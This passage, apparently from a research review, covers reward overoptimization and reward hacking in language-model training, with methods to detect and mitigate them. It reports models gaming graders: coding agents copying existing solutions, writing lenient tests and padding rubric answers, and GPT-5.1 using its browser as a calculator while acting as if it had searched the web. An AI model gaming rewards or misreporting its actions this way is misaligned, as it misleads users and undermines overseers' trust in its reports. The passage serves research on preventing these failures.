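| Fix | What it changed | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 | The prompts that users could choose | Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Removing the reward that favored creature words | Later reinforcement learning | No separate result |
| Filtering creature words from training data | What later models learn from examples | No separate result |
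| Adding an instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | The model's behavior while the instruction is present | No published rate before and after |

If the 2.5% and 66.7% shares still applied in March, retiring the personality would have removed about two thirds of the mentions without any change to the model. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model itself had become less likely to produce them. The instruction in Codex also doesn't change the trained model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

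Removing the reward stops further training from encouraging creature words, but the filter is still needed for those in outputs that OpenAI has already saved as training data. Choosing which words to filter takes some care, because the investigators also found overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### A controlled test of how the habit spreads

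In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced part of the creature problem with open models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on responses containing "goblin", using a different system prompt in each run, and measured how often the word appeared under other prompts.

When the training prompt was a playful mentor prompt similar to OpenAI's, the habit of mentioning goblins stayed mostly confined to that prompt. The rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was only 16.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9.6 points for the larger one.

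The habit spread much more if the model had already learned it without a system prompt. That earlier training reduced the average gap across three prompts from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Much of that drop is unsurprising, since the earlier training had already taught the model to mention goblins by default. But training on goblins first also made sycophancy spread more when the model learned it later, reducing the sycophancy gap from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

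These results fit OpenAI's explanation that reused outputs helped the habit spread. They don't confirm it, because Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models in these tests, whereas OpenAI's problem began with a reward.

To limit the spread, Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model under one prompt while applying a KL penalty to its responses without a system prompt. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

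They then used the penalty in reinforcement learning on coding problems with an exploitable grader. The table gives results under the training prompt, with the reported variation.

| Method | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% |
| KL penalty without a system prompt | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

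Both penalties nearly eliminated this form of hacking. The new penalty kept more of the accuracy gain, but its 3.5-point lead is small relative to the variation. The table also shows the ordinary penalty at only one strength, so a tuned version might do as well.

### Inference from incidents

OpenAI's explanation of the creature words is better supported than its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the investigators compared how the reward scored outputs for the same task. But neither account includes a control run, in which the same model trains without the suspect reward, so we don't know how much of either problem would have appeared anyway.

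OpenAI also doesn't say whether these runs used KL penalties, ensembles or most of the other mitigations studied in published experiments, so the incidents can't show that any of those methods failed. They do show that a deployed model can have a serious reward error despite good offline scores and favorable user tests.

Developers also choose which failures to disclose. Both accounts come from one company and concern habits that users could easily notice. A reward that made a model slightly more confident in its mistakes would be harder to spot, and a developer that found it might never publish the result. The lack of similar accounts from other developers is not evidence that their models have fewer reward errors.

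Incident reports also leave out the failures that safeguards prevented. A safeguard that stops 95 of 100 errors would leave 5 incidents, the same number as one that stops none of 5. To compare them, a developer would have to record the errors found before launch as well as after.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a way to collect some of this information at OpenAI. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and measure how often it misbehaves. After release, they repeat the measurement on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

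The simulation correctly predicted whether rates of different types of prohibited content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for a standard set of difficult prompts. In a retrospective test, it also detected that GPT-5.1 was using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, a behavior called "calculator hacking". For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

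Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during this period, although creature words were spreading then. Incident counts therefore depend on which changes a developer considers serious.

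## Whether rubrics, generative judges and verifiable rewards avoid the problem

Removing the scalar reward model, which turns learned preferences into a single number, may be the mitigation with the best record at frontier scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero entirely against fixed rules, used learned preference rewards only in a short final phase of R1's training, and dropped conventional reward models in DeepSeek-V4. Most mitigations repair the reward model instead, and no ensemble or KL penalty has a comparable public record.

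However, the developers published no ablation of the change, and GLM-5 still combines a scalar model with rules and generative judges. Studies from 2026 also found that policies exploited the replacements.

### How the replacements compute a reward

A verifiable reward comes from a program. If an instruction contains n constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword, the reward can be the share that the response meets:

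R = (v₁ + … + v_n) / n

Each v is 1 if the response passes that check and 0 if it fails.

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight w. A language model marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or unmet (s = 0), and the reward is the weighted share:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_n s_n) / (w₁ + … + w_n)

A response that meets criteria with weights of 3 and 2 but misses one with a weight of 1 earns 5/6, or 0.83.

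A generative judge writes an assessment before it gives a score or preference. Some judges write their own rubric first, but in *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider this too slow for large-scale training. Rubrics and generative judges both depend on a language model that can be wrong, whereas verifiable rewards come from a program that uses no learned judgment.

### Why errors among the best responses matter most

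*Chasing the Tail* (ICLR 2026) examines which reward errors do the most damage. It starts from the formula behind the earlier comparison of reference resets, in which the best policy under a KL coefficient of β has probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). As β shrinks, almost all the probability moves to the responses with the highest proxy scores, so errors in lower scores hardly matter.

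Suppose the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy gives the same spread of scores in a partly wrong order. The KL divergence then depends only on β, and the win rate against the starting policy is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with proxy score u. The next table applies the formula to a correct ranking and to two that reverse the order within one half of the responses.

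| β | Correct ranking | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Only errors in scoring the better half of responses make true quality rise and then fall under optimization. The analysis assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a reward model that gives a higher score to the longer of two equally good responses.

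### Rubrics built from strong responses

An 8-billion-parameter policy rarely writes responses good enough to teach these distinctions, so Zhang and colleagues used responses from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. In each later round, they scored a pool of responses with the current rubric, and GPT-4.1 revised the criteria to separate the two highest-scoring responses. The most varied pool came from 16 frontier models.

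In one medical example, two responses gave the same correct diagnosis and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one response mentioned such imaging. After all the revisions, the two scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical questions. GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger released model, and HealthBench scored them against criteria written by physicians.

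| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley-Terry model, with responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro added | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The first rubric did worse than either Bradley-Terry model, so the gain came from refining the rubric rather than from the format itself. The best rubric beat the better Bradley-Terry model by 3.7 points, but it also drew on responses from many more models. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, labeled the preferences and judged the win rates, so the HealthBench gain is more convincing than the win-rate gain.

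The evidence about overoptimization itself is narrower, because it compares rubrics only with other rubrics. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubric, or on one refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics declined much later. The results show a delay relative to weaker rubrics, but they don't measure how much rubrics reduce overoptimization relative to a scalar reward model. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs of high-quality responses, with ties counted as errors.

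### Rubrics that reward adding more

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. A better judge greatly reduces judge errors. When GPT-4o mini supplied the medical reward, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

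The gaps in the rubric remained. With the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained 7-billion-parameter policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of content, and very little penalized errors or padding.

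Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, address this with a reward called FORK. A language model splits a response into sentences and decides whether each one is both necessary and factually correct. Precision is the share of sentences that pass, recall is the ordinary rubric score, and in its simplest form the reward is

R = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a response has ten sentences, five of which pass, and a rubric score of 0.40. Adding ten more sentences, only one of which passes, might raise the rubric score to 0.45. The ordinary reward would rise, but precision would fall from 0.50 to 0.30 and the FORK reward from 0.44 to 0.36.

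The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, and GPT-5.4 judged the results.

| Reward | Rubric score | Precision | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% |
| OnlineRubrics, which adds criteria during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% |
| Overall preference of a language model judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% |
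| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% |

The ordinary rubric made responses almost four times as long as the untrained policy's and much worse. FORK's 65-point lead over that baseline therefore mostly reflects how badly the baseline failed. A simple reward based on a judge's overall preference between responses came within 2.6 points of FORK's win rate. FORK's clearer advantage over that reward is its higher rubric score. The ordinary rubric did less harm on science questions, where its win rate was 38.6% and FORK's was 61.5%.

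### Programs that check only part of a task

A program can check every constraint correctly and still reward a useless answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. The model wrote "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check. Three language model judges gave this answer an average quality of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint.

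Training on such checks can make the problem worse. In all three matched pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints than its DPO predecessor but gave lower-quality answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the pairs can't isolate the effect of the checks. The researchers isolated it in their own runs, where training on the constraint checks raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% and lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96 across five configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

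The fix, CALIF, measures how likely the starting policy would be to write the response if it saw only the question, without the constraints. The acceptable range runs from the likelihood of the starting policy's own answer with the constraints to that of its answer without them. A response inside the range that passes at least one check earns a bonus of 0.1. A response above the range earns nothing, because rewarding likelihood without a limit taught the policy to repeat predictable phrases.

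CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and raised constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, a gain less than half as large as the ordinary method's. A stronger KL penalty is the natural alternative to CALIF because it also favors responses that are likely under the starting policy. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the comparison does not show whether a stronger penalty would do as well. Stopping the ordinary run when constraint satisfaction reached 34.6% would be another useful test.

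### Penalties that change during training

Some developers will still need preference models, because nobody can write down everything that makes a story or a counseling session good. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the scalar reward model and add criteria only for the habits it wrongly rewards. They trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for 200 steps, once as a clinical counselor and once as a fiction writer.

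When the reward model was the only training signal, reward scores kept rising while results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic".

In their method, Dynalize, another language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses every five steps and proposes penalties for such habits. A smaller judge then checks every response, and the reward becomes

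R = reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty ends when the policy stops triggering it. On MindEval, a counseling benchmark, the average score late in training was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. GLM 5.2 had picked out the habits to penalize and also judged MindEval, so it may have favored responses without those habits. Under a second judge, Kimi K3, the score without penalties also fell, from a peak of 3.85 to 3.54 at the end of training.

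The team also tried correcting the reward model. They expanded the original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that targeted the discovered habits, retrained the reward model and used it to train a new policy. The new policy's exploits were mostly different, and its benchmark score again rose and then fell. This is a weaker test of retraining than the one by Wolf and colleagues, who repeated the cycle four times with new gold labels. Here the old reward model helped choose the preferred responses, so the new one could inherit its remaining errors.

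### Rewards for coding agents

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) that no fixed reward for coding agents stays effective as the agents improve. Users rarely specify everything they want, and training widens any gap between their intentions and the reward. The paper evaluates each kind of check on three properties.

| Check | Affordable at scale | Reflects what the user wants | Resists exploitation |
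|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly well |
| Language model judges | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Even unit tests need protection against copied solutions. The team had removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it, but the Qwen-Turbo agent still found and copied existing solutions in about 4% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so the reward favored copying.

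The team then filtered out tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions and monitored the agent's actions as well as its final code. Across three versions of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the share of tasks the agent solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both figures cover the same tasks, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the agent that hacked more.

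These results support updating the checks during training, but they don't show that every fixed reward must fail. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what arbitrary programs do. The theorem doesn't rule out checks that work on particular tasks, such as the mathematics rules used to train R1-Zero. The case for replacing the scalar reward model is therefore strong where an answer can be checked completely. For software and open-ended writing, the replacement is another proxy that needs its own mitigations.

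### Which findings about scalar reward models carry over

Rubric judges can also share errors. In the medical and science runs described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Both models accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred statements that weren't there and credited related but different claims. A stronger judge can therefore miss some of the same exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that avoids some of the uncertainty about a judge's errors, because researchers add known biases to the judge and observe how training exploits them.

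Tuned baselines matter as much here as before. *Rubric Dropout* tests leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. The table compares its 8-billion-parameter runs, which drop about half of the criteria, with the runs by Baldo and colleagues. "Late" is an average over the last part of training.

| Method and benchmark | Baseline, peak | Baseline, late | With the method, peak | With the method, late |
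|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric dropout, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Rubric dropout, ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Dynalize, MindEval | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Dynalize, EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Stopping the baseline at its peak removes most of rubric dropout's advantage. On ResearchQA, the baseline's best checkpoint is 10 points better than rubric dropout's late average. Dynalize keeps at least half of its lead at the peak, so it is the more promising of the two, although small differences could be due to chance.

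Developers may also be able to find the peak without an outside judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes measuring the probability the policy assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when the rubric is removed from the prompt. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

Gao and colleagues' fitted curves are less likely to hold for rubrics, because their reward models had no maximum score and a rubric score can't exceed 100%. In the medical baseline for rubric dropout, the training reward averaged 98% late in the run, after the independent score had started to fall. The proxy reward is a poor axis for comparing methods when it has so little room left to rise. The 2026 studies mostly plot quality against training steps, which doesn't test whether Gao and colleagues' formulas fit.

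Gains from ensembles are also uncertain, because judges that apply the same rubric share its omissions. All three frontier models on the panel rated the trained policy as better when they used the rubric, so averaging their scores would have rewarded the same wordy answers. Rubric dropout varies the criteria instead of the judge, but near-duplicate criteria weaken it. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%, and in the experiments, block dropout gave better results at every model size than dropping criteria independently.

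## Designing a decisive experiment on a limited budget

Researchers have tested mitigations against tuned baselines, with repeated seeds and at several model sizes, but apparently never with all three in one experiment. A team with open models and about 25,000 GPU-hours could run that experiment. Measuring how a mitigation's gain changes with model size takes most of that compute, so the team has to use less elsewhere without distorting the result.

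### The procedure

The experiment starts with a claim that a result could refute. One such claim is that, at 32 billion parameters, policies trained against an ensemble beat policies trained against a tuned single reward model by at least 2 points of win rate. A 95% interval for the gain that lies entirely below 2 points would refute it. By contrast, "ensembles reduce overoptimization" is compatible with almost any outcome.

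Next, the team chooses the smallest models that still overoptimize. To find them, it trains the baseline until an independent score has clearly peaked and fallen. If the score never falls, the mitigation has little to correct and a null result is uninformative. Models can also be too small for a useful test. Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter reward model, for example, agreed with the judge less often than chance.

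The experiment should test the mitigation within a training recipe that developers would use, because its effect can depend on the recipe's other components. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised a basic recipe's projected final pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. In their full recipe, removing the extra precision made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model, but keeping it helped a larger one.

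Both arms (training with and without the mitigation) then get equal tuning, and the final runs use new seeds.

A test of a mitigation that retrains the reward model also needs a control for the retraining. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edited a reward model by changing some of its training labels. The control was a "placebo" reward model, retrained on the same response pairs with labels that reproduced the original model's preferences. Differences between the two arms therefore came from the changed labels, not from retraining.

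Before the final runs, the team sets one rule for choosing a checkpoint in both arms, such as picking the one a validation judge scores highest. Then people, or a judge unrelated to both the reward model and the validation judge, compare the chosen checkpoints and some later ones.

The team also registers its analysis in advance and publishes every run. Wang and colleagues set numerical criteria for each hypothesis and dated every later decision. When they noticed that the scores of two reward models they meant to compare differed in spread by a factor of 1.35, they cancelled those runs before looking at any results and started again with equal spreads. They report that the whole project used about 3,450 GPU-hours, including failed and discarded runs, and that the runs in the paper account for about 2,950 of them.

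### Why a change with size is expensive to detect

The gain at one size is a difference between two averages. The change in the gain between two sizes is a difference between two such differences, so it has twice the variance and needs twice as many runs in each group. It also involves four groups instead of two. If runs have a standard deviation of σ points, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of Δ points takes a total of about

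gain at one size: 31.4 × σ²/Δ² runs

change in the gain between two sizes: 126 × σ²/Δ² runs

The table uses a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Effect to detect | Total runs |
|---|---|
| A 4-point gain at one size | 8 |
| A 4-point change in the gain between two sizes | 32 |
| A 2-point change in the gain between two sizes | 128 |

These figures use the normal approximation. Allowing for the small sample raises the first to about 10 and changes the others much less.

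Suppose a mitigation gains 4 points at 2 billion parameters and 2 points at 32 billion. Showing that the benefit has halved takes 16 times as many runs as showing the original gain. A more typical experiment, with three seeds per arm at each of two sizes, can reliably detect only changes in the gain of about 7 points or more, so it could miss the complete disappearance of a 4-point gain.

Pairing the arms, so that both use the same preference data and prompts in each repetition, reduces the number of runs needed. If independent runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 2.8. If pairing lowers this to 2, detecting a 2-point change takes 64 runs instead of 128.

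Doing more of the repetitions at the smaller size also saves compute. If a run at the larger size uses 16 times as much compute, 16 pairs of runs at each size use as much as 544 small runs. Forty pairs at the smaller size and ten at the larger measure the change just as precisely, but use only as much compute as 400 small runs.

### How cheaper methods can mislead

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training, so a team can draw 1,000 responses per prompt once and reuse them to test any number of reward models. But best-of-n can't test a mitigation that changes the optimizer, and success there may not carry over to reinforcement learning, as Coste and colleagues found with their conservative ensembles. It is therefore useful mainly for ruling out very poor reward models.

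Training a small adapter instead of all the weights saves memory. It also restricts how the policy can change, which could reduce overoptimization in both arms and hide the benefit of the mitigation being tested. The team can check this by running several pairs that train all the weights at the smallest model size. If the mitigation helps more in those runs, the adapter results understate its benefit.

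Measuring the gain at several model sizes lets the team extrapolate to models it can't afford to train, but the errors grow quickly. Suppose the team measures the gain at 2 and 8 billion parameters, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic size axis to 200 billion. The prediction has a standard error of 2.8 points, even if the true gain follows a straight line. Adding a third, larger model reduces this error and lets the team check whether the line is straight.

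Sharing one reward model across repetitions saves little compute when reward models are small. In Wang and colleagues' work, sampling, scoring and reward model training together took less than 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 2,950 for reinforcement learning. Sharing also makes the result depend on one reward model's particular errors. It is better to use the same preference data for both arms within a repetition, then train new reward models for the next one.

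Dropping arms that look weak early in a run can discard the best one. Wang and colleagues ranked six edits to a reward model by how they changed the gap between proxy and gold reward. The ranking after about 25 steps was largely the reverse of the ranking after 200, with a rank correlation of −0.77. A team should therefore stop a run early only for a failure it defined in advance, such as most responses reaching the length limit, and record the stopped run as a failure for that arm.

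### Predicting results before training

Some recent methods predict the outcome of a run from its early stages, from smaller runs or from the reward scores alone. They can help a team decide which runs to pay for, but none has predicted the gain from a mitigation at frontier scale.

#### Extending the curve of a partial run

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. A program checked the answers, mostly to mathematics problems. They described the pass rate R on held-out problems after C GPU-hours with the formula

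R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the policy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645. After the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. For Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000 also matched the later results. The form of the curve was important, because a power law fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run up to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the policy would eventually solve every problem.

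Three repetitions of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the researchers treat differences under 0.02 as noise. The next table uses their fitted values for two batch sizes and assumes both runs start at a pass rate of 0.40.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

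A team that compared pass rates at 8,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch and end up with the worse policy. Comparing fitted ceilings could avoid this mistake if the runs are long enough to estimate them.

The main limitation for overoptimization research is that this curve never falls, so it can't describe a policy whose true quality peaks and then declines. Each fit also covers a single model size, so it predicts the result of a longer run but not of a larger model. Gao and colleagues' formulas allow for a decline, but they extrapolated successfully only for best-of-n sampling.

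Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested similar predictions on a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A team therefore has to measure a mitigation's side effects on other skills directly.

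Cheng and colleagues also compared the S-shaped curve with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often nearly identical for the first 200 steps and separated later. The steadily rising curve predicted the mathematics-only run better, but the S-shaped curve did better when the training data included coding problems. So a close fit to early results isn't enough to decide which curve to extrapolate.

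#### Simulating the onset of reward hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when reward hacking will become dominant in a coding run. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses hack the reward. In the main experiment, a policy could hack the reward by writing lenient tests for its own program.

For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, hacks the reward or does something else. At every simulated step, it samples responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. A successful hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others.

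Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight recipes. The recipes varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each recipe gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

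Both methods had exactly zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the study records the final step instead. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still more accurate.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger policy take. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders. In real training, hacking became dominant an average of 96.6% later with these orders than with four standard ones. Because details of the training recipe have such large effects, both arms of a mitigation experiment should use the same problem order and number of responses.

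SimHack has only been tested on two known loopholes in one pool of coding problems, with policies trained through adapters. The larger policy has only about a fiftieth of the parameters of a frontier-scale model. SimHack also needs a detector that can label a response as a hack. With a learned reward model, quality often declines gradually through padding or formatting, and there may be no clear line between an honest answer and a hack.

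#### Forecasting the effect of a reward model edit

Wang and colleagues forecast how a policy will react to a changed reward model before training on it. They sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For a feature f, such as the number of list items, the forecast change is

κ × average over prompts of Cov(f, r_new − r_old)

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the feature get more reward. The factor κ reflects how far training moves the policy.

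Suppose four responses to a prompt have 2, 4, 6 and 8 list items, and the new reward model changes their scores by +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. The covariance between the number of list items and the score change is −0.05. If other prompts give the same covariance and κ is 41, the value fitted for list items after 200 steps, the policy should write about two fewer list items per response.

The main experiment used policies and reward models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team continued training each of six trained policies separately with the placebo and with each of eight edited reward models, for a total of 54 runs. It excluded two edits from the main analysis under a rule set in advance, because responses became extremely long. For the other six edits, 20 feature changes had the same predicted direction from every starting policy, and the forecasts got all 20 directions right. The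 forecasts also explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list items and length.

The method also worked when the team replaced the reward model with better ones, either trained on more data or built from a different base model. With κ fixed from the earlier runs, the forecasts explained 66% of the changes.

Forecasts of quality were less dependable. For the six edits, the predicted ranking by gold reward correlated at 0.89 with the actual ranking over steps 20–30, but the ranking had reversed by step 200. The three real upgrades kept their order. The researchers also applied the method to 13 earlier reward changes, such as length penalties, whose outcomes they already knew. The method ranked changes in the gap between proxy and gold reward almost perfectly, but correlations for gold reward were only 0.28 to 0.51.

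The 54 runs took 770 GPU-hours, whereas a forecast only requires sampling and scoring. Forecasting is therefore a low-compute way to check whether an ensemble, for example, will shorten responses, but it can't replace training for finding out whether the final answers will be better.

### A complete design for one mitigation

This design tests an uncertainty-weighted ensemble of four reward models. In each repetition, the team draws 5,000 comparisons at random from a pool of about 60,000 and trains four reward models on them with different seeds. One arm uses the ensemble, and the other uses one of its members. Both arms run PPO with a KL penalty for 600 steps, starting from the same policy and using the same prompts in the same order.

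At each size, the reward model has a quarter of the policy's parameters, so the design tests the effect of enlarging both together and can't separate their individual effects. Costs are in units of one run with a 2-billion-parameter policy, on the assumption that the cost of a run is proportional to the policy's size.

| Policy | Each reward model | Tuning runs | Final pairs | Final runs | Cost per run | Total cost |
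|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.5B | 24 | 40 | 80 | 1 | 104 |
| 8B | 2B | 8 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 112 |
| 32B | 8B | 6 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 416 |
| Total | | 38 | 60 | 120 | | 632 |

Each arm gets half of the tuning runs, which cover the learning rate, the KL coefficient and, for the ensemble, the weight on disagreement. The baseline tuning runs also show whether overoptimization occurs at each size. If it doesn't, the team lengthens the runs before starting the final ones.

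The 158 runs use as much compute as 632 runs at the smallest size. At the speed of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a 600-step run with about 2 billion parameters takes roughly 40 GPU-hours, so the total is about 25,000 GPU-hours. For comparison, Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours, on newer chips, for each run that removed one component from their recipe.

#### Judging

A validation judge scores each run's responses to 500 prompts every 50 steps, and the run's stopping point is its highest-scoring checkpoint. A judge from an unrelated model family then compares the two arms' responses to 2,000 new prompts, once at their stopping points and once at step 600. The 60 pairs require 240,000 automatic comparisons. The main result is the ensemble's win rate at the stopping points minus 50 percentage points, averaged over the pairs at each size.

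People make 1,000 comparisons per size at the stopping points and 500 per size at step 600. At three minutes each, the 4,500 comparisons in total take 225 hours. Those at the stopping points measure each win rate only to within about 3 points, so the human comparisons are mainly a check on whether people and the automatic judge prefer the same arm.

#### Decision rule

The number of pairs is based on an assumed standard deviation of 2 points in the gain from pair to pair. Variation between training runs alone would give about 1.7 points, as in Singh and colleagues' paired experiments, and judging a limited number of prompts raises it to 2. After the first ten pairs at the smallest size, someone outside the team calculates the actual standard deviation without revealing which arm is ahead. If it is larger than 2 points, the team adds more pairs.

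The team treats 2 points as the smallest gain worth the extra reward models and applies the following rule to the 95% intervals.

| Quantity | Supports the ensemble | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 32B | Entirely above 2 points | Entirely below 2 points |
| Loss of gain from 2B to 32B | Entirely below 2 points | Entirely above 2 points |

Any other result is unresolved, and so is any result at 32 billion parameters if people prefer the opposite arm. The intervals should extend about 1.4 points on either side of each estimate. If the true gain at 32 billion parameters is 4 points, the design has roughly an 80% chance of showing that the gain exceeds 2 points. If the gain is the same at both sizes, the design also has about an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss.

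If the measured gain is 5.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 4.8 at 32 billion, the ensemble passes both tests. If the gain at 32 billion is only 1.0 point, its interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, which leaves the first test unresolved. But the gain would still have shrunk by 4 points between the two sizes, and the interval for that drop lies entirely above 2 points, which is a strong reason not to expect a 5-point gain in a larger model.

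Extending a straight line through all three sizes to 200 billion parameters gives a prediction with a margin of about 2 points. This assumes that the trend continues, which the experiment can't test.

### What one published ablation would add

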